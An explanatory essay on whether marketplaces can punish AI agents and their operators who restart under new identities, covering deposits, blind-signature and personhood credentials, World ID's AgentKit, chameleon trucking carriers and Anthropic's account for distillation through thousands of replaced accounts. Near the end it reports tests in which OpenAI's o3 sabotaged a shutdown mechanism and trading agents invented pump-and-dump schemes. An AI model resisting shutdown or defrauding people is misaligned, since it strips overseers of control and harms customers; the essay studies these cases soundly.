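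An AI agent that writes faulty code, leaks a customer's files or lies about a product usually doesn't sign contradictory messages in the process. A marketplace can turn a few offences into double signing by requiring agents to sign records. If an agent must sign a receipt for each numbered ticket it sells, two receipts for the same ticket prove that it sold the ticket twice. If it must sign a log of its actions, it can't safely show different versions to a customer and an auditor. But a consistent log may still be false, and a receipt doesn't prove that the ticket was genuine. The marketplace needs a human or automated judge to settle such questions, which introduces the delays and wrongful forfeitures that Ethereum largely avoids.

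If most forfeitures come from operators who misconfigure their software, as on Ethereum, a flat and heavy penalty will mainly drive out honest people. Ethereum instead penalises isolated offences lightly, which works because one double vote is harmless. Light penalties would not suit a market where a single theft by an agent can ruin a customer. A scale based on severity is closer to what such a market needs. Polkadot's *Offenses and Slashes* describes one for another proof-of-stake network, with penalties from 0.01% to 100% of the stake.

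Slashing also doesn't keep the operator out. Ethereum permanently removes the slashed key, but it checks only the signature and the deposit amount before admitting a new one. An operator slashed for a single offence can add about 0.07 ETH to what it gets back and start again under a new key. An operator with another 32 ETH doesn't have to wait the 36 days. This hardly matters for an attack by a third of the stake, since each new attempt would cost another $27 billion.

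## Can a credential that cannot be replaced do the work of a deposit?

An operator that loses a deposit on Ethereum can post another and start again. If each person could get only one identity and could never replace it, a ban would last, and it could deter people who have no money to deposit. With no deposit and no way back, the deterrence condition becomes

p × V_good ≥ g

In the running example, catching one theft in five is then enough to deter theft. The threat of a ban does not deter someone who joins only to steal once, because that person does not value staying. A ban also does not compensate the victims, whereas a marketplace can repay them from a deposit.

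### One name each, without knowing whose

Friedman and Resnick call names that cannot be replaced "once-in-a-lifetime identifiers". An intermediary gives each person at most one per arena, which might be an auction site or a group of support forums. People can still use ordinary names, but other players defect against anyone who does, so nobody has a reason to use one. A player who chooses a once-in-a-lifetime identifier in effect promises not to come back as someone else.

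The mild rule of punishing only the previous period's offenders fails when players can easily take new names, but it works when they cannot replace their identifiers. With a turnover of 0.1, a cheat gains 1 and can expect to lose 1.8 in the next period. This loss is the same for rich and poor players because they lose cooperation, not money. An entry fee high enough to deter the rich would keep out the poor, but a free identifier that cannot be replaced deters both groups without excluding anyone.

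The intermediary must know who has already applied, but it doesn't need to know which identifier each person uses. Friedman and Resnick explain this with an envelope and carbon paper:

1. Alice writes her new name on a letter, puts it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real signature.
2. The intermediary checks her signature and makes sure she has not applied before. It then signs the outside of the sealed envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter.
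3. Alice takes the envelope back, removes the letter and shows it to the other players. The intermediary's signature proves that the new name is valid, but the intermediary never saw the name.

Online, the new name is a public key, and cryptographers call the procedure a blind signature. Alice disguises the new key by multiplying it by a random factor and signs the request with the private key for her real identity.

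A toy version of RSA, a common signature method, shows how Alice can remove the disguise and keep a valid signature. The intermediary signs a number by raising it to the seventh power and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33. Anyone can check a signature by cubing it and keeping the remainder, which gives back the original number. Alice's new key is 5. She picks the random number 2 and cubes it to get 8. She then multiplies 5 by 8 to get 40, which leaves a remainder of 7. The intermediary signs the 7 and returns 28. Alice divides 28 by 2 to get 14, which is a valid signature on 5 because 14 cubed is 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5.

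The intermediary has seen only 7 and 28. Almost any other key could have turned into 7 with a different random number, so the intermediary can't tell from its records which key is Alice's. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long so that nobody can work out the secret exponent.

The intermediary might still guess from the timing who owns an identifier. If Alice is the only person to apply on Monday and one new identifier appears in the game that evening, it is probably hers. Friedman and Resnick suggest waiting a random length of time before using a new identifier. This helps only if other people apply in the meantime.

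### Pseudonym parties

Friedman and Resnick's protocol assumes that everyone already has exactly one real digital identity to sign with. Ford and Strauss (2008), in *An Offline Foundation for Online Accountable Pseudonyms*, looked for a way to remove that requirement. Everyone has one body, while people can have several phone numbers, credit cards or even passports, and some people have none.

They compare the internet to a masquerade ball. The organisers can punish a guest who misbehaves by pulling off his mask or by throwing him out with it on. The second punishment preserves his anonymity, but it works only if the organisers refuse latecomers, since he could otherwise change costume and walk back in.

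They propose holding "pseudonym parties" in many places on the same day each year. Everyone who attends gets a certificate and a hand stamp that takes a few days to wear off, so nobody can collect a second certificate at another party. The certificate, a piece of paper with a login name and password, lets the holder open one account on each participating service. The organisers' server hides the connection between those accounts. Nobody shows identification, so the server has no real names to leak. But it can link accounts that belong to the same certificate, which the intermediary in a blind-signature scheme could not.

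Ford and Strauss expected costs similar to those of elections, which a United Nations study put at $1 to $3 per voter in developed countries. They saw that dishonest organisers could print extra certificates for themselves, and suggested that groups of organisers check each other's procedures.

A ban under this scheme lasts until the next party. Ford (2015), in *Let's verify real people, not real names*, considers that enough for most abuse, because an abuser's power comes mainly from having many pseudonyms at once. This argument is less convincing for theft. If an account earns 500 a year, a ban costs its owner 500 just after the party but almost nothing the day before the next one. A marketplace could let honest members link their new certificate to last year's account and treat everyone else as a newcomer. A thief would then have to pay newcomer dues, but so would anyone who had lost last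 year's password.

### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea for an internet full of AI systems that can pass for people. It requires that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to trace how the holder uses it, even if the issuer and the online services work together. The issuer could be a government, a company or a charity, and it could check passports, scan irises or rely on people vouching for each other.

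In one design, the issuer keeps a list of public keys and lets each person add one. To open an account, the holder's phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the service that the holder has the private key for one of the listed keys without revealing which one. The phone also computes a number, called a nullifier, from the credential and the name of the service. A credential always produces the same number at the same service, so the service can recognise a banned holder who tries to sign up again. The same credential produces a different number at another service, and nobody can match the two.

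### What people can use in late 2026

The largest scheme is World ID, from a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Users prove that they are unique humans by having a device called an Orb scan their irises. The project announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. By March 2026 it was reporting nearly 18 million verified people in more than 160 countries, or about 0.2% of the world's population, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. Of the other schemes that Adler and colleagues list, Proof of Humanity had about 17,000 members in 2022 and Idena had a few thousand.

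World has struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up (Axios, *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*, 2026). In July 2026 its foundation raised $52 million to expand the system on Zoom, Tinder and Docusign (Dina, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*, 2026). In October World launched tools for banks that include checks on AI agents (Singal, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, 2026). People in more than 150 countries can now download its identity app, but they still have to visit an Orb to prove they are human (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*).

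AI agents can already act under a World ID using AgentKit, a tool that World released as a test version in March 2026. Documentation from Browserbase, which runs web browsers for AI agents, describes the steps. The operator registers a cryptocurrency wallet in a public registry that links it to a verified person. The agent signs each request with the wallet's key, and the service checks the signature and the registry. The signed message names the web address and soon expires, so a thief who copies it can't use it for long.

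The search company Exa gives such agents some free searches. Exa's *What is AgentKit?* explains that two agents backed by the same person share one allowance. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans behind AI* describes a sale of 500 hats, limited to one per verified person, where running more agents did not improve a buyer's chances.

These services use the credential to ration benefits, which is easier than using it to punish. An unregistered agent can still pay to use Exa, so an operator who lost the use of a World ID would lose only the free searches. Payment alone may not be enough where supply is limited. In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, the engineer argues that ticket sellers need to require proof of a human as well as payment, because swarms of agents could otherwise buy up the tickets at any price.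 For a ban to be as strong as it is in Friedman and Resnick's model, services would have to refuse agents without a credential or treat them much worse.

### Borrowing someone else's credential

A banned operator may be able to use another person's credential. Someone who never uses a marketplace loses nothing if it bans them, so they might rent out the use of their credential there cheaply. The rent then works like an entry fee. If the rent is 20 and the marketplace catches half of all thefts, the rent deters only thefts worth up to 10.

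Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be very reluctant to let others use their real identities. That seems right if lending an identity puts a bank account at risk. But a personhood credential protects privacy by keeping a person's accounts separate, which also makes the credential safer to rent out, because a ban from one service doesn't apply to the lender at others. Ford and Strauss had no answer to the related problem of a rich person paying people to attend pseudonym parties and hand over their certificates.

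People who lend out an identifier would have more to lose if it covered a broader arena. Friedman and Resnick ask whether one identifier should cover eBay's auctions of Beanie Babies (soft toys), all of eBay, or every auction site. If it covered every site, a lender would risk losing access to all of them, and buyers could see more of each seller's history. But a seller of sex toys may not want to sell children's toys under the same name, and a member of Alcoholics Anonymous may not want comments made there linked to anything else.

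Even a cheap rental market would limit large Sybil attacks. If 1% of World's users rented out their credentials, 180,000 would be available, which is too few for someone who wants a million accounts on one service but plenty for whitewashers, who need one at a time. Adler and colleagues warn that if a service lets each credential open unlimited accounts, "authentication farms" will appear, where people verify accounts and pass them to AI systems. If the limit is one account per credential, each person can do this only once per service.

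Issuers can also make borrowed credentials less reliable by requiring regular checks that the original owner still has them, or by letting the owner cancel them. Buyers will pay less for a credential the seller can cancel. But a banned operator could then whitewash by reporting its credential lost and asking for a clean one. If the issuer deliberately keeps no record of who holds which credential, it can't tell which one to cancel, or carry the ban over to the replacement. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes, or short expiry dates so that people who lose a credential don't have to wait long for the next, but short expiry dates would also shorten bans.

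### People who can't or won't get one

Friedman and Resnick's identifiers don't exclude the poor, provided that everyone can get one. But about 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures Adler and colleagues cite, and refugees may find it especially hard to get or keep one. Others live far from World's iris-scanning Orbs or refuse to be scanned. World plans to let agents' owners use passports instead, which would help people who object to iris scans but not those without papers.

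Making the credential optional helps less than it seems to. In Friedman and Resnick's model, people choose the special identifier because everyone defects against those who don't. Adler and colleagues expect that if trustworthy owners can easily verify their AI agents, customers will similarly suspect unverified ones. The credential therefore works only to the extent that people are worse off without it.

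Adler and colleagues would prefer services to require credentials for extra features rather than for basic access. Services could also require them only when an account could do a lot of harm. Khachaturov, Schnyder and Mullins (2025), in *Tiered Anonymity on Social-Media Platforms as a Countermeasure against Deepfakes*, propose this for social media. Small accounts would stay pseudonymous, and those with more influence would have to link privately to a legal identity. They point out that Reddit's volunteer moderators already tend to set stricter entry rules as their communities grow. A marketplace could let unverified agents take small jobs, but it would have to watch for operators that split a large theft among many small accounts.

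### Who controls the issuer?

An issuer that everyone depends on could refuse to serve certain people, choose which services may check its credentials, or secretly create extra credentials for itself. A hostile government could keep dissidents from getting credentials, for example by restricting the necessary hardware. Privacy is also a concern. Several governments have investigated or restricted World's data collection, though some had lifted their bans by 2024. According to The Defiant, critics argue that cryptography can't remove all the risks of a global identity system built on iris scans.

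Friedman and Resnick accept a monopoly issuer within each arena, because competing issuers would have to tell each other who already had an identifier. They propose auctioning the role of issuer, fixing the fee and turnaround time by contract, and auditing the winner to check that it issues only one identifier per person.

Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers, each giving a person at most one credential. People could then avoid an issuer they distrust, or turn to another if they lose a credential. But bans become weaker. Suppose a marketplace accepts five issuers and catches every theft. A person with all five credentials can steal 100 four times, losing a credential each time, and then work honestly with the fifth. This caps the damage at 400 per person, which may be tolerable for spam but not for larger thefts. Issuers could compare their lists to prevent this, but some people will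 have chosen one issuer to avoid dealing with another. I think a marketplace that handles large sums should accept few issuers, and that a discussion forum can accept many.

### When the ban is a mistake

A marketplace that wrongly takes a deposit can return it with interest. A wrongful ban on someone with an irreplaceable credential is harder to correct, because the person has no legitimate way around it and the marketplace can't give back the years they spent shut out of their trade.

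A penalty that nobody can escape doesn't have to be permanent. In Friedman and Resnick's model, one period of punishment is enough. Suppose an operator earns 50 a year from an identity for ten years, or 500 in total, and the marketplace catches half of all thefts but wrongly punishes 5% of honest operators. Deterring a theft of 100 then requires a loss of about 222, the same as with a deposit, so a suspension must last roughly four and a half years. An honest operator can expect to lose about 11 through mistakes, compared with 25 if every ban lasts for life. Long bans still make sense for people whom no penalty deters, because they keep those people out.

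The holder can appeal a ban without giving up their anonymity by signing the appeal with the banned account's key, which proves the account is theirs. Adler and colleagues also stress that people need to be able to find and understand the rules before they break them. Keeping arenas separate limits the damage from a bad decision, since a person wrongly banned from an auction site can still use their bank, but it also makes credentials cheap to rent.

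### One person with thousands of agents

A limit of one credential per person lets a service count all of a person's agents together, however many that person runs. The service can allow a thousand agents with one owner a single vote, free trial or ticket between them. In an auction, they can't pose as a thousand rival bidders to push up the price. But if a marketplace allows each person one seller's account and any number of jobs, the owner can still take on a thousand jobs at once, so the marketplace also needs to limit the amount of work per person.

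The effect on deterrence depends on how many of the agents cheat. Suppose each of the thousand has business worth 500 to its owner, and one proven theft gets them all banned. The owner would lose 500,000, which is enough to deter a single theft of 100 even if the marketplace catches only one theft in 5,000. But if all thousand steal at the same time, the owner gains 100,000, and the chance of a ban must again be at least one in five to deter them.

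Banning all of an owner's agents for one offence is also harsh on honest owners. If each agent has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a ban by accident, an owner with a thousand agents has a 63% chance of losing the whole business within a year. It would be more sensible to suspend the agent at fault and reduce the number its owner may run, saving a full ban for repeated or coordinated offences.

Counting agents also doesn't show what each one has permission to do. South and colleagues (2025), in *Position: AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation*, call for systems, built on existing web login technology, that let people formally delegate authority to agents. A personhood credential shows that some human is behind an agent but doesn't identify that human, so a customer who has lost money can't use it to find someone to sue. It also doesn't show which company profits, so a firm with 200 employees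 could register its agents under one employee's credential and, after a ban, move them to another employee's.

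## Can a penalty follow the operator to its next identity?

A company that loses one employee's credential can carry on under another's, but it usually keeps the same staff, premises, equipment and bank account. An enforcer that recognises these can attach the old record to the new name. Changing names then gains the operator nothing, if the enforcer seldom misses a match and acts before the new identity has earned much.

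How often it can afford to miss depends on how often the offender can try. In the running example, identities are worth 500, a theft earns 100, the system catches half of all thefts, and there is no deposit. If a banned operator had only one chance to return, recognising it 40% of the time would be enough to deter the theft. But a rejected operator can normally apply again. If the system recognises it with probability a at each attempt, and each attempt costs c, getting back in costs c/(1 − a) on average. As long as that is less than a new identity is worth, the condition becomes

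p × c/(1 − a) ≥ g

If a new identity costs ten cents, the system has to recognise a returning offender 1,999 times out of 2,000. At $20 per identity, nine times out of ten is enough. Both figures assume that a failed attempt to return doesn't make the next one easier to recognise.

### Trucking companies that come back under new names

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates trucks and buses that cross state lines in the United States. It gives each company, or carrier, a USDOT registration number and records the company's inspections, crashes and fines under it. FMCSA can order a dangerous carrier off the road, but some owners then register what looks like a new company and continue operating. This is a form of whitewashing, and people in the industry call these firms chameleon carriers.

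In August 2008 a bus crash in Sherman, Texas, killed 17 passengers. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) had ordered the company behind it off the road two months earlier. At that time a banned owner could reapply online with the same company name, address and phone number, and FMCSA had no process for noticing, according to *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012), a study by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office.

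Some owners made little effort to hide their old identity. In 2009 GAO described a Californian bus company that FMCSA had shut down over an unpaid fine of about $5,000. Its apparent successor displayed the old company's brochures and business cards on the counter. FMCSA later shut down the successor, also over an unpaid fine.

#### How GAO looked for suspects

For the 2012 study, GAO compared the registration details of carriers that applied from 2005 to 2010 with those of every carrier registered since 1974. It gave points for each match:

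- 2 points each for the same social security number, employer tax number or Dun & Bradstreet number (a commercial identifier for a business location);
- 1 point for the same phone number;
- 1 point for the same company name together with the same officer's name, and nothing for either alone;
- half a point for the same address.

These weights partly reflect how common each kind of match was. The records contained about 10 million pairs of carriers that shared an address and 3 million that shared a name, but only 201 that shared a social security number.

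A new carrier became a suspect if its match with an older carrier scored more than 1.5 points and the older carrier had a motive to disappear, such as a severe crash, a fine, an out-of-service order or a bankruptcy. GAO flagged a 2009 applicant that shared a name, officer and phone number (2 points in total) with a carrier that had a crash and an out-of-service order. Another applicant matched an older carrier on six details, worth 6.5 points, but GAO did not flag it because the older carrier had no such motive.

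GAO found 759 suspects among the 2005 applicants and 1,136 among the 2010 applicants. Most of this 50% increase came from growth in the number of applications, since the share of applicants who were suspects rose only from 1.5% to 1.7%.

Of the suspects from all six years, 18% later had a crash that killed or injured someone, compared with 6% of other new carriers. Recklessness may not be the only cause of this difference. GAO's count included thousands of new carriers that left the industry soon after applying, and a company that never puts a truck on the road can't crash. An owner who already has trucks and customers is probably more likely to start work. Whatever the cause, suspects do crash more often, which is a good reason to inspect them first.

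#### Why a match is not proof

Owners also register new companies after a divorce, a death or a move, or to start a different business. Trucks change hands, one carrier leases vehicles from another, and unrelated firms choose the same name.

GAO checked whether such coincidences could explain all its matches. In 2009, 0.58% of the older carriers with a motive to disappear matched a new applicant, compared with 0.23% of those without one. If all the matches had been coincidences, the two rates should have been about the same.

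These figures also allow a rough estimate of how many matches were innocent. About 207,000 older carriers had a motive, and 1,198 of them matched a new applicant in 2009. If the owners of those 207,000 carriers re-registered for innocent reasons as often as other owners did, about 470 of the 1,198 matches, or 39%, were innocent. The same calculation for 2010 gives 46%.

The true share could be higher, because GAO counted bankruptcy as a motive, and a bankrupt owner may start again legally. It could also be lower because, as FMCSA pointed out to GAO, some owners change names before the agency has recorded any violation, so they appear to have no motive.

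The formula also misses real offenders. FMCSA's *The Implementation of a Risk-Based Vetting Methodology to Identify Chameleon Carriers* (2013), a report to Congress, describes a prototype that applied GAO's scoring to 3,742 recent applications. FMCSA thought the prototype promising, but noted that new applicants often have no Dun & Bradstreet number, so the agency lacks one of the strongest clues when it vets them.

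FMCSA then tested the scoring on past applications that it knew were from chameleon carriers. According to its 2014 report, the scoring flagged only some of them. Lowering the threshold caught them all, but it also sharply increased the number of other applications that staff would have to check by hand. The riskiest cases took about ten times as long to examine as ordinary ones. Computer screening therefore removes the easy cases but leaves staff to examine the hard ones.

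#### Why FMCSA first checked only buses and movers

After the Sherman crash, FMCSA's specialists began to examine every application from companies that carry passengers for hire, and in 2009 they added household movers. A single bus crash can kill many people, and dishonest movers had been holding belongings until customers paid more than the agreed price. These two groups were also small enough for the specialists to examine every application, at about 2% of all applicants in 2010.

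Six specialists together reviewed about 175 applications a month. At that rate, FMCSA, which had just over 1,000 staff, would have needed nearly 190 specialists to check all of the roughly 66,000 applicants in 2010. It also had no legal power to reject private carriers, such as a shop chain that runs its own trucks, and these could start work as soon as they had a registration number.

GAO objected that freight carriers made up 94% of its suspects and that crashes involving large trucks killed 3,380 people in 2009, compared with 254 for buses. It calculated that two or three more specialists could cover the freight suspects if a computer picked them out. FMCSA thought it would need more than that.

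From August 2008 to May 2011, FMCSA approved 3,248 of the 5,777 applications it examined and rejected 1,408. Applicants withdrew another 594, and the remaining 527 came from movers who switched to applying as freight carriers, which FMCSA did not examine this way. Officials suspected that some of those who withdrew or switched were avoiding scrutiny, much as spammers left .cn addresses when the registry tightened its rules. FMCSA also rejected applicants who ignored its questions or were unfit for other reasons, so the number of rejections is not a count of chameleon carriers.

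#### Who has to prove what

An applicant with a suspicious match has to explain it, and FMCSA can refuse permission if the explanation isn't good enough. Once a carrier has permission, FMCSA must prove that the carrier is the old company under a new name.

When GAO did its study, the legal test for holding a new company liable for an old one's obligations varied by state. In Texas, the new company was liable only if it had expressly accepted the obligations. In New York, a case could fail if the two companies had ever operated at the same time. A 2010 ruling then left it unclear whether state or federal law applied, so FMCSA gathered evidence for both. Cases that had taken its southern office three to six weeks began to take six to twelve months.

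Even a successful case didn't cost the owner much. The fine for a first attempt at evading the rules was $200 to $500, while applying for permission to operate cost $300. FMCSA's officials recognised that a larger fine gives an owner who can abandon the company a stronger reason to do so.

### What has changed since 2012

In May 2012 a single federal test for chameleon carriers took effect. FMCSA can now merge the records of an old and a new company, and if the old one was under an order to stop, FMCSA can also order the new one off the road. Of all the measures in trucking, merging the records comes closest to making a penalty follow the operator. In February 2016 FMCSA extended its vetting to all new applicants, including freight carriers, and GAO marked every recommendation from its study as implemented.

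FMCSA now checks everyone in some way, but we can't infer from this how many offenders the checks stop. The *Safety and Accountability in Freight Enforcement Act* (SAFE Act), a bill from U.S. Senators Young and Kim, would require GAO to estimate how many chameleon carriers are on the road and how many deaths they have caused since the 2012 study.

The bill would also require FMCSA to build a screening tool within a year. The tool would look for shared owners, managers, addresses, vehicles, drivers and insurance policies, among other things, but an FMCSA employee would make each decision. A rejected applicant would receive a list of the factors the tool flagged and have 30 days to correct the application. FMCSA would then have 30 days to make a new decision. Two years after the tool's introduction, the transportation department's inspector general would report on rejections, errors and any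 reduction in severe crashes.

Sharing the list of flagged factors is fair to honest applicants, who otherwise can't know what to explain, but it also shows real offenders which details exposed them. By contrast, FMCSA keeps secret the six questions its auditors use to uncover links between new carriers and old ones.

A second bill, the REVOKE Act, would let the transportation secretary immediately deactivate certain USDOT numbers, according to FleetOwner's *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules* (2026). It would speed up enforcement against carriers already on the road, while the SAFE Act focuses on recognising chameleon carriers when they apply. Both bills were still proposals in late October 2026, when *Catching chameleons* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) compared them.

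Congress could also require new rules through the law that funds federal highway programs. A 2005 highway law required FMCSA to write a rule about company officers who repeatedly evade regulations. The next such law could be the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion House bill from May 2026 that would fund roads, transit and rail until 2031, according to the National Association of Counties (NACo, 2026).

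The bill has moved slowly. In July the chairman of the House transportation committee postponed a floor vote until after the August recess (Ogozalek, 2026, *Graves*). Congress later moved the deadline for renewing the existing programs to 11 December (Obando, 2026, *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*). The bill had still not passed in early November, when Davis (2026) argued in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* that the next Congress should write a new one.

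### Replaced accounts at an AI company

Truck owners generally replace one company with another, but resellers of AI services can replace accounts by the thousand. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Distillation means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from doing it with Claude.

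Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The exchanges averaged roughly 700 per account, which might not look unusual for a busy programmer.

The companies reached Claude through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

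#### What gave the accounts away

A single request often looked harmless. Anthropic noticed the campaigns because hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of similar requests, all aimed at the same narrow skill. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns.

Linking the accounts did not show who ran them, so Anthropic also used IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same users. It reported that this data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with the company's published product plans.

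Anthropic said it had high confidence, but it is accusing competitors and used the same statement to argue for limits on chip exports to China. It published its conclusions without the underlying records, so outsiders can't judge how strong the matches are. A truck owner can at least contest a match in a formal proceeding.

Behaviour is a more useful clue here than in trucking because there is so much of it. The more accounts an operator uses for one purpose, the more examples there are of its requests. This helps against a Sybil attack, but less against a whitewasher with one account, who leaves few examples and might look like any other customer.

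#### Why the bans did not deter

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so the three companies had no legitimate accounts to lose. V_good in the deterrence condition was therefore close to zero for them before they sent the first request, and a ban only left them without access, as they had been at the start.

The resellers did stand to lose their stock of working accounts. Anthropic has not published how long the accounts lasted, but if each lasted 30 days, a network that wanted to keep 20,000 would have to open about 670 a day. At ten cents each, this would cost $67 a day. If Anthropic banned each account after a single day, the network would need 20,000 new ones daily, for $2,000. Faster bans raise the cost in proportion, but fake accounts are so cheap that a company training a valuable model may be able to afford even a thirtyfold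 increase.

Banning all the linked accounts at once hurts the network more than banning them one by one, because it has nothing to offer its customers until it has built up new accounts. An enforcer therefore has a reason to wait until it has found most of the accounts. But the requests continue in the meantime, and no ban can recover the answers a company has already collected. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but by then the campaign had produced most of the 16 million exchanges.

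#### Checking identities more strictly

Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups, which fraudulent users had exploited most. Like FMCSA's vetting, this puts the burden on the applicant at entry. Anthropic can independently check that a university or start-up exists, and either is harder to replace than an email address.

The statement gives no figures for how many fraudulent accounts the new checks stopped. FMCSA's experience suggests that other account types should be examined too, because some users who can no longer sign up as students may open another type of account instead. The resellers also used outside cloud platforms that offer Claude, so stopping them depends partly on how carefully those platforms check their own customers.

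Anthropic also shares signs of these campaigns with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, which may make it harder for an operator caught in one place to start again in another. It is developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for ordinary customers. If that works, it will reduce g, the gain from the offence, even for accounts that Anthropic never identifies.

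### Trucks and accounts compared

| | Chameleon carriers | Replaced AI accounts |
|---|---|---|
| What links identities | Owners, officers, tax numbers, addresses, phones, vehicles | Network addresses, payment methods, timing, content of requests |
| Time needed to return | A few weeks to more than two months with vetting | Almost none if the network has spare accounts |
| Time needed to act | Weeks to years if the carrier contests the case | Possibly quick for one account, longer for a whole network |
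| Likely innocent matches | Family firms, sold or leased trucks, common names | Colleagues who share a network or a payment card, a reseller's other customers |
| Who pays for checking | The agency, plus applicants who have to wait | The AI company, plus customers who have to verify themselves |

The best way to link a new trucking company to a penalized one is through things the operator can't easily do without, such as trucks, drivers and insurance. Roadside inspectors have caught chameleon carriers by noticing another company's name under fresh paint. An AI customer's payment card or network address is easier to replace, and a reseller can supply both. But the customer can't easily change the purpose of its requests, because a company that wants to copy Claude's programming skills has to ask about programming.

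#### Speed

An operator that returns quickly loses little, even if the enforcer always recognises it eventually. Suppose a truck owner can re-register in a week and FMCSA takes nine months to prove the connection. The owner is off the road for about one week in 40. If vetting makes each return take two months, the owner loses about 18% of its working time, even though FMCSA still takes nine months to prove the connection. Honest applicants have to wait too, so a delay at entry is a form of newcomer dues.

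A delay is much less effective against a reseller that keeps spare accounts. The enforcer would have to recognise those accounts before anyone uses them, when there is almost no behaviour to compare.

#### Mistakes

An AI company that bans every account sharing some feature with an offender may shut out people whose only link to the offender is a workplace or a reseller. Some of a reseller's customers may not know that the accounts behind the service are fraudulent. Sharing matches between companies makes this worse, because a mistaken match at one could lock a customer out of several.

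When FMCSA finds a match, it usually asks the applicant for an explanation. This is reasonable because perhaps 40% of GAO's matches were innocent. But it takes staff time, and an AI company with millions of customers would have to limit its questions to a small share of them. Staff time was a problem for FMCSA too, even with far fewer applicants.

A marketplace can also admit matched newcomers on stricter terms. Suppose 1,000 applicants resemble banned operators, and 400 of them are honest. If the marketplace rejects them all, the honest ones lose identities worth 500 each, or 200,000 in total. If it instead asks each applicant for a deposit of 200, the honest ones lose only the interest, which at 5% totals 4,000 a year. A returning thief would have to post the same 200, which is enough to deter another theft in the running example. Deterring a company from copying an AI model would take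 a far larger deposit, and the AI company would have trouble setting the amount because it can't easily tell what the model's answers are worth to a competitor.

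## Which AI agent is there to punish when copies are free?

A trucking company that changes its name usually keeps its trucks, which an inspector can recognise. An operator that restarts a banned AI agent may also keep everything that made the agent work, but all of it is files. The operator can copy them to another computer in seconds, and they may look much like the files of thousands of honest agents.

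Suppose an operator runs an agent that sells used laptops on an online marketplace. The agent is a folder containing instructions, a memory of past dealings, code that connects it to email and payment accounts, and the private key for its seller account. To decide what to do, it sends text to a large language model run by an AI company. The agent takes a payment of 100 for a laptop that doesn't exist, and the marketplace proves the fraud. What should the marketplace, or a court, act against?

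### Four possible targets

The smallest target is the instance, a single running copy of the program. Stopping it interrupts any other fraud in progress and erases whatever it had not yet saved. The program's files remain, so the operator can start an identical instance almost at once. Fining an instance achieves nothing, because it has no money apart from the operator's.

The marketplace could instead penalise the configured agent, meaning the instructions, memory, tools and key together. Banning its account would take away its ratings and customers. If the marketplace also hosts the files, it can delete the memory, and a replacement would have to learn again which suppliers are reliable. But an operator with a backup can put a new key in the folder and bring the same agent back under another name for ten cents. A fine can take the money in the account, but there may be none if the operator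 empties it every evening.

Banning the underlying model would stop every copy of the agent and every honest agent that uses the same model. It wouldn't stop the operator, who could connect the old instructions and memory to a competitor's model, or to a downloaded one that no company can withdraw. Penalising the model's developer makes more sense if the fault lies in the model, since the developer can retrain it to change how later copies behave.

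A fine on the operator takes money that restarting the agent can't recover. A ban on the operator covers all its future agents, as long as the marketplace recognises the operator. Someone else could still run the agent's files, though. The threat of punishment can only deter fraud that the operator would choose to commit or could prevent.

That last condition may often fail. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, cite an experiment in which AI agents trained to trade shares developed pump-and-dump schemes unprompted, pushing up a price to sell to others at the top. If the laptop seller invented its fraud in a similar way, a careful operator might have had no warning. Fining the operator would give it a reason to supervise its agents more closely or stop using them, but an operator can't watch every decision without losing most of the benefit of having an agent.

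### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues therefore distinguish "thin" identification, which connects an AI's act to the human behind it, from "thick" identification, which picks out the AI actor itself so that a penalty can influence whatever made the decision. By an AI actor they mean a lasting group of AI systems that pursue the same goals.

They explain the second task with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either behaves badly, Anna gets the blame. Punishing Anna will never deter Betty if Betty doesn't care about her. If instead both twins are content as long as either gets what she wants, punishing only one still fails, because the other remains free to pursue their shared aims. Anna might even confess to what Betty did. A court has to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

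Copies of an AI agent could resemble either pair. If the laptop seller's goal is that laptops get sold, stopping one instance doesn't set back that goal while a copy carries on, but if its goal is to make the sales itself, a copy's sales don't achieve it.

It's hard to tell which is the case. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. The evidence is slight, since the warning might only have made the models treat shutdown as a more serious obstacle to their task.

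Even if we knew one copy's goals perfectly, we could not tell how many agents there are. A single job may involve models from several companies and dozens of instances, some of which exist for only seconds. An agent may also last for years while its operator replaces its model, instructions and memory one at a time. Two instances may behave alike for different reasons.

### Rebuilding identity friction

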